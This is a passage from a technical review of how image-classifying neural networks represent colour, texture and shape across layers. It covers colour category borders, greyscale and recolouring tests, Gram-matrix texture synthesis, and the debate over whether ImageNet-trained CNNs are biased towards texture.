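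The crucial test was to shift the training bands slightly and repeat the whole procedure. The borders between bands should move with them if the network represents hue evenly, but stay in place if it represents hue in categories. With four to nine bands, borders kept appearing at about seven places on the colour circle, though they were not completely fixed. The distribution of their movements overlapped by 74% with a simulation of true categories and by 48% with a simulation of borders that move freely.

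A second method started from random sets of seven borders and searched for the set that made colours easiest for a new classifier to learn. Over 12 runs, it found much the same borders, except between green and turquoise. The researchers also gave ten people a similar task, matching a central colour to one of seven discs whose hues varied between trials. The participants' borders largely agreed with the network's, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green one.

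As a control, the researchers trained the same architecture on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. This network's hue borders did not resemble human colour categories, so the colours in the photographs cannot be the whole explanation. However, grouping ImageNet's colours by similarity gave borders that partly matched.

De Vries and colleagues studied only the network's final layer. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tested six depths in 28 networks, 26 of them based on ResNet-50. At each depth, Akbarinia trained a linear probe to pick the odd one out of four shapes by colour. The probe was then given sets with no clear odd one out. Two shapes were in a test colour, and the other two were in typical colours from two different categories, such as red and orange. If the probe picked the orange shape, the test colour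 counted as closer to red. Akbarinia repeated this for every pair of eight categories to give each test colour a name, then compared these names with the ones people use.

The first layer tested had no human-like colour categories. Agreement with people usually peaked in the middle layers and then fell, and was never highest in the final layer. Among 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, the best agreement ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks trained to classify objects did well, while those trained to detect edges in the flat image did no better than chance.

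The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 68% agreement with human colour names, no better than a simple baseline that chooses the nearest typical colour by distance in red, green and blue values. But when Akbarinia counted only confident answers, the baseline's accuracy fell to a third, while the networks' scores barely changed.

De Vries and colleagues found human-like colour categories in the final layer, whereas Akbarinia found that agreement with people declined there. De Vries and colleagues tested whether category borders stayed in place when the training bands moved, and a border can do this without lying exactly where people put it. They also used only fully saturated, bright hues, while Akbarinia's test colours varied in lightness and included brown and pink. A final layer could therefore have stable borders around the colour circle and still classify many other colours differently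 from people.

Training also affects how much colour structure remains in the later layers of vision transformers. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared distances between colours in eleven of these models with the overlapping colour categories that people use. All eleven had a human-like structure in their early layers, but only the two trained to reconstruct missing parts of images kept it through to the final layers, possibly because reconstruction requires exact colours. But the models also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

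### Removing or changing colour

Greyscale tests show how much a network's output changes when colour is removed. The error rate for VGG-M's best guess rose from 27.50% to 51.12%, as mentioned in the first section. The share of images whose correct label was missing from its five best guesses also rose, from 10.14% to 26.37%, so in many of the extra errors the correct label ranked below fifth.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) ran the same test on two versions of ResNet-34. One was an ordinary network trained on colour photographs. The other was trained on the same photographs but also learned to imitate a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness.

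| Network | Error in colour | Error in greyscale | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 27.5% | 51.1% | 23.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.1% | 37.6% | 11.5 |
| ResNet-34 with event-camera teacher | 30.3% | 35.4% | 5.1 |

A rise in error has two possible causes. The network may have lost evidence that it uses, such as the yellow of a lemon, or the image may be of an unfamiliar kind. In a grey photograph, colour units are inactive and the black-and-white detectors described earlier become active over the whole image. Later layers then receive a combination of activations that was rare in training, which could cause errors even for an object whose colour is irrelevant.

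Training a new network on greyscale photographs would make them familiar, but the network could learn to use other cues in place of colour. Its accuracy would therefore measure how much colour adds to what a network can learn, rather than how much the original network relied on it. Switching off colour units inside the original network is also a flawed test because, like greyscale photographs, it gives later layers an unusual combination of activations.

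Comparing the two ResNet-34 networks partly addresses this problem. Both learned from the same photographs with the same random changes, so grey images should have been about equally unfamiliar to both. The ordinary network's error still rose more than twice as much as the other's, which suggests that the difference comes from how it had learned to use colour. The comparison cannot show how much of the ordinary network's 11.5-point rise came from its use of colour and how much from the unfamiliarity of grey images. The random changes included changes to colour, which may also help explain why the ordinary network's error rose less than VGG-M's.

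Giving a network images with the wrong colours usually lowers its accuracy more than removing colour does. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on six datasets and tested them on original photographs, greyscale versions and versions with the colour channels swapped, which turns red strawberries blue. Networks trained in the ordinary way did best on the originals and worst on the swapped versions. The size of the effect depended more on the dataset than on the architecture. For example, removing colour lowered accuracy far more on a dataset of 200 bird species than on one of 37 cat and dog breeds.

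Some of the extra harm from the wrong colours could be due to their unfamiliarity rather than to their misleading the networks. By Singh and colleagues' measure, the swapped images for one of the datasets differed more from the training images than the grey ones did (0.10 compared with 0.06). Adding random colour changes during training reduced the harm without improving accuracy on the original photographs. This does not separate the two causes, because such training makes odd colours more familiar and also makes colour less useful.

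In hue tests on AlexNet and the VGG networks, Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that accuracy was lowest, and below that for greyscale images, when they rotated hues by about 90 degrees. This fits the tuning of late units, which prefer blue and orange. A 90-degree rotation replaces both with hues that few late units prefer, while a 180-degree rotation only swaps them. If the strangeness of the colours alone caused the errors, the 180-degree rotation might be expected to reduce accuracy most. The result does not prove that the tuning caused the errors. Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found that recolouring was more likely to cause misclassification in images that strongly activated colour-sensitive units.

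A probe may still be able to predict an object's colour after the image is converted to greyscale. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this with pairs of photographs that showed an object in its usual colour and in an altered one. Probes could hardly decode the altered colour from greyscale versions of these photographs, but they could still decode the object's usual colour from both photographs in a pair. A probe that predicts "yellow" for a grey banana is probably using features that identify the banana. High probe accuracy for colour in a deep layer can therefore come partly from object identity, even when the layer no longer carries the colour of the pixels.

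## How does the coding of texture and shape change with depth?

Texture and shape are harder to separate than colour, because both consist of edges and lines. The main difference is that shape depends on the positions of these edges and lines, while texture does not. Swapping the hairs in a patch of fur still leaves it looking like fur, but a cat with its ears and paws swapped is no longer cat-shaped. Researchers have used this difference to define texture mathematically, to classify units, and to build test images that combine the outline from one photograph with the surface from another.

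### Texture as units that are active together

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by which units in a layer are active at the same positions. For units $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, they compute

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

where $F^l_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at position $k$. The values for all pairs of units form the layer's Gram matrix. Because the sum runs over every position, it records how strongly two units are active together but not where.

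Suppose one unit responds to red, another responds to stripes, and the layer has four positions:

| Image | Red unit | Stripe unit | Red × red | Stripe × stripe | Red × stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stripes on the left | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Red stripes in scattered places | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| A red patch beside grey stripes | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 8 | 18 | 0 |

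The two images with red stripes have identical Gram matrices, although the stripes are in different places. The image with grey stripes contains as much red and as many stripes, but the last entry of its Gram matrix is zero because the red and the stripes never overlap.

To test the description, Gatys and colleagues synthesised new textures. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image's Gram matrices in VGG-19 matched those of a source photograph. For each layer they included, they minimised

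$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij} - \hat{G}^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $N_l$ is the number of units, $M_l$ is the number of positions and $\hat{G}^l$ is the new image's Gram matrix.

Matching only the first layer, conv1_1, produced images with little structure, close to noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the original. Each additional layer added larger structures. Matching every layer up to the fourth pooling layer, pool4, produced textures that were almost indistinguishable from most of the originals, although it sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. By the formula given earlier, a unit's receptive field in VGG-19 is 3 pixels wide at conv1_1 and 124 pixels wide at pool4.

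When the source was a photograph of an object, the generated image kept local arrangements but scrambled the global one. The intact regions were larger when more layers were included. The Gram matrix therefore discards the positions of the units but keeps the arrangement that each unit detects within its receptive field.

This affects how to interpret another of their results. They trained linear classifiers to predict ImageNet categories from each layer's Gram matrix, and accuracy rose with depth. At pool5, the last pooling layer, the correct category was among the classifier's top five predictions for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. The classifier therefore needed little information about where pool5 units were active. The units themselves may still encode shape, so this does not show that the network recognises objects by texture alone. A pool5 unit's receptive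 field is 268 pixels wide, more than the 224-pixel image, so a single unit could respond to the layout of a whole object.

Successful synthesis also doesn't prove that a layer has learned to encode texture. Gatys and colleagues found that synthesis failed when they used VGG-19 with random weights, and concluded that learned filters were crucial. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, then produced good textures with a single layer of random filters. Their best version used filters of eight widths, from 3 to 55 pixels, and its textures often rivalled those from VGG-19, though they were less varied. They suggest that the earlier attempt failed because the optimisation stopped too soon.

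Gram matrices from the random filters also separated patches of ten textures about as well as those from VGG-19. Much of the success therefore comes from the Gram matrix itself, which researchers calculate outside the network. The matrix can capture texture information in a layer's correlations even if no unit responds to texture and no later layer uses those correlations.

### Units that respond to texture

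Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, measured single units in a close variant of AlexNet. They used synthetic versions of 15 natural textures, together with noise images that had the same spatial frequencies but none of the textures' more complex regularities. For each unit they computed

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

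where $r$ is the unit's response. A unit that responds to a texture at 72 and to its matching noise at 50 scores 0.18.

The average preference for texture over noise was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. The first layer's low value makes sense, since the noise contains the stripes that its Gabor filters detect. The average rises similarly in macaque visual cortex, from about 0 in the first area to about 0.12 in the second. When Laskar and colleagues replaced the weights of both layers with random ones, the second layer's average dropped to 0.01, so the preference depends on training. Random filters can therefore supply the correlations needed for synthesis without preferring texture.

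A unit that responds more strongly to texture than to noise might still respond only when the elements of the texture are in particular places. Cadena and colleagues' varied visualisations of VGG-19 showed that this is true of only some units. One unit in conv3_1, where receptive fields are 24 pixels wide, responds to a dark grid of a particular scale on a lighter background, wherever the grid is and whatever its angle. Another unit responds to a circular form in the lower half of its receptive field, and still responds if the form changes size or colour, but not if it moves. Cadena and colleagues call units like the grid unit texture detectors and units like the circle unit shape detectors.

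They turned the distinction into two measurements:

- **Tolerance of shifts.** They optimised an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that crops from anywhere in it would activate the unit as strongly as possible. They then divided the average activation from these crops by the average from the unit's own varied images. A texture detector scores high because any piece of a grid is still a grid.
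- **Tolerance of averaging.** They averaged pairs of the unit's varied images pixel by pixel and measured how much activation survived. Averaging two grids in different positions destroys the pattern, but averaging two circles in the same place leaves something circular, so a shape detector scores high.

Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in the third group of layers, conv3, although a complex cell would score high on both. Most units fell between the extremes. Within conv3, units in deeper layers tended to tolerate shifts less, so position starts to matter more over these layers even though receptive fields grow with each layer.

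The pattern does not hold for every network. In the early layers of ResNet-50, where receptive fields are of comparable size, Cadena and colleagues found essentially no texture detectors, while units that tolerated averaging were common. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were trained on the same photographs and are similarly accurate, so the difference probably comes from their architectures. The difference may also explain why style transfer between images works better with VGG features. ResNet-50 could still contain texture information spread over many units.

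### Estimating the share of a layer that encodes each cue

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how much of a layer encodes texture and how much encodes shape, by which they mean an object's silhouette. They used style transfer to repaint photographs of single objects with five different textures, then followed these steps:

1. Make pairs of images that share a shape, by taking one photograph in two textures. Make other pairs that share a texture, by taking photographs from two categories in the same texture.
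2. For each unit, calculate the correlation between its responses to the two images in a pair, over many pairs of each kind.
3. Add up the correlations of all the layer's units to get a shape score and a texture score.
4. Convert these scores and a fixed baseline score into shares of the layer with the softmax function.

If a unit responds only to silhouettes, repainting the object should hardly change its response, so its correlation will be high for pairs that share a shape and near zero for pairs that share a texture. With $s$ for a score and $s_0$ for the baseline, the share for shape is

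$$\frac{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}} + e^{s_{\text{texture}}} + e^{s_0}}$$

The baseline's share represents everything else that affects the layer. Islam and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary ImageNet with networks trained on a stylised version, in which random textures replace the original ones so that texture no longer predicts the label.

| Layer | Shape, ordinary training | Texture, ordinary training | Shape, stylised training | Texture, stylised training |
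|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv1 | 17.0% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| AlexNet conv2 | 20.7% | 27.2% | 21.1% | 27.7% |
| AlexNet conv3 | 20.6% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 23.2% |
| AlexNet conv4 | 21.2% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| AlexNet conv5 | 21.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 21.0% |
| AlexNet fc6 | 18.8% | 28.7% | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| AlexNet fc7 | 18.0% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 stage 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
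| ResNet-50 stage 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 stage 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50 stage 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50 stage 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, the texture share falls and the shape share tends to rise through the convolutional layers. In AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs, the trend reverses in the fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Training on stylised images hardly changes the layers before conv3 in AlexNet and stage 4 in ResNet-50, and its effects are largest near the output. These effects are easy to undo by fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned in this way had a shape share of only 18.4% in stage 5.

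The percentages are softmax outputs, not counts of units. Softmax never returns zero, so a layer with no correlation for shape would still receive a share. BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 restricted to small image patches, give an idea of how large this minimum might be. One that used patches only 9 pixels wide, far too small to contain most silhouettes, still had a shape share of 13% in its final stage. The shares in ResNet-50's first three stages are about the same, at 12.5% to 14.6%. Short pieces of contour that survive repainting could account for some of these shares, but the shares are poor evidence that early layers encode silhouettes.

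The shares also must add up to 100%, so a layer's texture share can fall just because its shape score has risen. They describe what a layer responds to, not how the network classifies. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) applies the same estimate to final convolutional layers and calls the result the model's "shape and texture bias", a phrase other researchers use for classification behaviour.

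Islam and colleagues tested silhouettes more directly by training a small convolutional read-out on each frozen stage of ResNet-50. One version had to separate the object from the background, and another had to give every pixel a category. The scores are average IoUs, as percentages:

| ResNet-50 stage | Object against background | Category of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
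| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The object's category becomes easier to decode after stage 4, but its outline does not. Islam and colleagues call the amount of shape information in the early stages surprising. However, the same kind of read-out scored 48.0 on the final stage of an untrained ResNet-50, so the scores for the first two stages are not impressive.

The read-outs may not depend purely on shape either. When Islam and colleagues tested the networks on repainted photographs, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7 at separating object from background, compared with 60.3 for the network trained on stylised images. Unfamiliar images could explain part of the ImageNet network's drop, but a read-out can also find an outline from the change in texture where fur meets grass, and repainting removes that change.

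They also tested whether the units identified as shape-specific mattered more to the read-out. Removing the 300 most shape-specific of stage 5's 2,048 units lowered the object-against-background score from 70.6 to 61.6. Removing 300 texture-specific units lowered it to 66.3, but removing 300 units associated with neither cue lowered it to 62.9. The units labelled as encoding shape were thus barely more important for finding the outline than those associated with neither cue.

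### Reading shape and texture from the same images

Hermann and colleagues trained probes to classify the shape and texture of images such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. The probes classified shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, but texture more accurately than shape in ResNet-50. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Layer | Shape | Texture |
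|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer after pooling | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, last block before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

In AlexNet, probes decoded shape more accurately than texture in every convolutional layer, although texture accuracy rose with depth. Shape accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers while texture accuracy kept rising, the same reversal that Islam and colleagues found. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell when the network averaged each channel over all positions. This averaging discards the arrangement of the parts, but it also cuts the probe's inputs from about 100,000 to 2,048, and either change could explain the drop. The number of inputs cannot explain a loss of shape accuracy between AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers, because they are the same size.

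The comparison between layers is more reliable than the comparison between cues, because the shape probe had more training examples than the texture probe. Each category had ten shape photographs but only three texture images. Hermann and colleagues held out one of each for every test, which left nine photographs per category to train the shape probe and two images to train the texture probe.

The test images made up 40% of the set, which implies that they included every image with either a held-out shape or a held-out texture. If so, the probe had already seen the shape photograph, in another texture, for about three-quarters of the test images, but had seen the texture for only about a sixth. This would make shape easier to decode from both networks. AlexNet's higher score for shape may therefore partly reflect this advantage, while ResNet-50's higher score for texture is more striking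 because the test favoured shape.

### What the repainted images confound

Hermann and colleagues' images, like those used by Islam and colleagues, come from style transfer, which does not separate shape from texture cleanly. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well many networks recognised the shape in Hermann and colleagues' images with how well they recognised silhouettes and edge drawings of the same categories. Across categories, shape recognition correlated with recognition of edge drawings but not of silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images seems to be mostly local. Texture recognition also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, which suggests that the images contain pieces of the objects from which the textures were taken.

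The two cues can also differ in strength. In one image combining a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In an earlier experiment that Hermann and colleagues reanalysed, people told to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time. ResNet-50's probes were right 80.9% of the time, so they must have used patterns that people do not recognise as elephant skin or cat fur.

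Those patterns may be especially easy for a convolutional network to detect, because style transfer creates them by matching statistics computed inside such a network, such as the Gram matrices of VGG-19. The kind of network under study therefore partly defines what counts as "texture" in these tests.

### Does texture information rise or fall?

Ordinary photographs avoid these problems. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, collected 1,000 pictures of clothing in ten patterns, including stripes, leopard print and paisley. They averaged each ResNet-50 channel over all positions, then assigned each picture the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. They did the same with 1,000 pictures sorted by colour.

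| ResNet-50 | Pattern | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 58.7% | 90.0% |
| First group of blocks | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Second group | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Third group | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| Fourth group | 92.5% | 78.4% |

Pattern recognition improves up to the third group of layers and then hardly changes, while colour recognition peaks early and then falls. Because a nearest-neighbour test does not reweight the channels, this fall shows that other properties dominate the distances between pictures in late layers. A trained probe might still recover colour from those layers.

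de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found a similar rise in a much larger comparison. They computed Gram matrices for 5,640 texture photographs at five depths in 12 networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. At each depth they sorted the photographs into 47 clusters by the distance between their Gram matrices, then measured how much the clusters revealed about 47 labels that people had given, such as "striped" and "woven". A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information. In most networks the figure rose with depth and was highest at the last layer tested, but it never exceeded about 2.7 bits.

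Better object recognition could account for some of this rise. If many photographs labelled "braided" show hair, a layer that recognises hair will group them even if it doesn't encode the braid. The low maximum could also be partly due to the method, since clustering uses raw distances and a trained probe might extract more information.

Even so, VGG-19 does not seem to organise textures as people do. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people three greyscale textures for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick the odd one out. The textures were either photographs or imitations of them made by three methods of increasing sophistication. The internal representations of three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did. The comparison included only one convolutional network, so the result may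 not apply to others.

These studies and Hermann and colleagues' probes all find that texture becomes easier to identify through most of the convolutional layers. Islam and colleagues, however, estimate that the texture share falls from 35.0% to 24.5% between AlexNet's conv1 and conv5. The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. In Islam and colleagues' pairs, both images have exactly the same texture, so an early unit that responds to fine vertical stripes will react similarly to both, which produces a high correlation. To recognise a kind of texture, a layer has to treat different examples alike, such as wide and narrow stripes or two photographs of elephant skin. Early layers can be very sensitive to a particular texture and still be poor at this.

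The high texture share in early layers does not require training. Islam and colleagues found that ResNet-50's final stage was most sensitive to texture at the start of training, and the texture share fell as the network learned.

Some of that sensitivity may be to colour, because two images painted with the same texture usually share its colours. Many first-layer filters in AlexNet respond mainly to colour, and they would give correlated responses to such a pair even if the patterns were different. When Islam and colleagues compared their estimate with Network Dissection, they counted colour detectors as texture detectors, so that comparison cannot separate the two cues either.

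## Which cues do trained networks rely on when they classify?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests networks on images made so that shape and texture point to different labels. Burgert and colleagues replied in 2025 with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, which weakens one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy is left. Both papers study a network's answers rather than the contents of its layers.

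### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They added 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle" texture was many bottles together. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, then used style transfer to apply the textures to the objects. This produced 1,280 images, of which 1,200 had a shape and a texture from different categories.

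Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose among the same categories. The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the image's shape and its texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

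Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture. When Hermann and colleagues ran the test on their own ResNet-50, it chose the shape's label for 11.7% of the images and the texture's label for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 divided by 60.1, or 19.5%, and the remaining 40% of the images did not affect the score. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

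The shape-bias score also depends on how much fine detail reaches the network. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) took a large CLIP model with a shape bias of 60% and blurred its test images without retraining the model. The more they blurred the images, the higher its shape bias rose. They use this to explain the 99% shape bias of Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted for classification. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels across, which removes much of the texture before classification.

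### Classifying from small patches

A network can do well using only local cues if the ImageNet categories allow it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that even the last convolutional layer had a receptive field of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The resulting networks, the BagNets mentioned in the previous section, compute the evidence for label $c$ as

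$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

where $f(x_p)$ is the vector of features from patch $p$, $w_c$ holds the label's weights and $P$ is the number of patches. The average ignores where the patches are. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, the network's five best guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%.

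BagNets can classify most of ImageNet without global shape, but this does not show that texture alone is enough, because a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak. Much of the evidence in Brendel and Bethge's examples came from object edges and from animals' eyes and legs. Some useful patches were shortcuts. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch.

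Ordinary networks share some of this behaviour. Brendel and Bethge used texture synthesis to scramble photographs while preserving their local patterns, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked separate patches of an image, one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking each patch add up exactly to the effect of masking them all, if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper networks. VGG-16 is therefore more like a BagNet than ResNet-50 is.

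### How training changes the bias

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is inherently easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, labelled by either shape or texture. Both networks learned to classify by shape. On large letters built from small copies of another letter, where the two tasks have the same best possible score, they learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

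This points to ImageNet training as the source of the bias, and one cause is a standard way of varying the photographs. During training, the network sees random crops that may cover as little as 8% of a picture. A small crop can cut off most of a dog's outline but still contain plenty of fur. With centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images added to the effect:

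| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape's label | Texture's label | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortions and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

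The share of shape answers more than tripled, so worse texture recognition alone does not explain the higher score. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five points.

The training objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks trained on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Some of these tasks raised shape bias and others lowered it, but all the networks still classified images by texture more often than by shape.

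Geirhos and colleagues changed the bias more by training a ResNet-50 on the stylised version of ImageNet described in the previous section, in which texture does not predict the label. This network had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can favour either texture or shape, depending on which one predicts the labels in training. BagNets did not learn to classify the stylised images nearly as well. With 9-pixel patches, the correct label was among the top five predictions for only 10.0% of stylised images, compared with 70.0% of ordinary ones.

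### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object to the conflict images on three grounds:

1. The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of contour, as mentioned in the first section.
2. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence over the whole image receives more signal for texture than for shape.
3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

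An experiment in the appendix to the original paper is relevant to the second objection. Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which suggests that the painted backgrounds had contributed to it. However, filling a silhouette also removes the object's inner contours, so the two sets of images differ in more than their backgrounds.

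The evidence on the third is less direct. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to name the texture, those people still showed a substantial shape bias. But they used the same icons, and people find many of these textures hard to recognise, as the previous section explained. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues, people correctly named about 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. This difficulty may account for part of the difference between people and networks.

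Burgert and colleagues also suggest that a cue may win a conflict just because it is conspicuous, not because the network depends on it.

### Weakening one cue at a time

To measure how much networks depend on each cue, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- **Without global shape:** they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles.
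- **Without local shape:** they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- **With reduced texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tends to keep strong edges.
- **Without colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a share of accuracy on the originals.

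| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. The six-by-six shuffle also lowered people's accuracy the most, though by far less than it lowered the network's. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting its most probable category instead raised the standard ResNet-50's figure to 36.1% without local shape and 84.0% with reduced texture, so the order stayed the same.

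Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the six-by-six shuffle. The network may have learned to use other cues, or the shuffled images may have differed less from its training images, because the modern recipe includes images with a rectangle erased or replaced by part of another photograph. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect the results. A recent design does not guarantee the improvement, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0%.

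The pattern also held beyond the 16 broad categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% with reduced texture. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical datasets and five satellite datasets. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which included skin lesions and blood cells. The exception was chest X-rays, which are already grey. Reducing texture caused large drops in accuracy on all five satellite datasets, and removing colour also noticeably reduced it. Shuffling image tiles reduced accuracy less in both fields than it did for ordinary photographs.

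The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the images, the labels and the details of training. Many satellite categories, such as farmland, have no characteristic outline, and farmland cut into tiles still looks like farmland. But the filter may affect more than texture in satellite images. A house can be only a few pixels wide, so smoothing fine detail could erase the house as well as the surface of its roof.

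Pretraining the networks on ImageNet made the satellite results less extreme, in some cases shrinking the loss from removing texture or colour by up to 20%.

### Were the changes equally strong?

A larger fall in accuracy shows greater reliance on a cue only if the researchers removed comparable amounts of each cue. Burgert and colleagues did not remove comparable amounts, by their own measures. On a scale where 1 means no loss, they scored texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well edges and brightness gradients match those of the original image.

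| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Six-by-six shuffle | 1.000 | 0.176 |

The shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, but the filter left about half the texture. ResNet-50 therefore reached 79.5% accuracy with texture weakened rather than removed.

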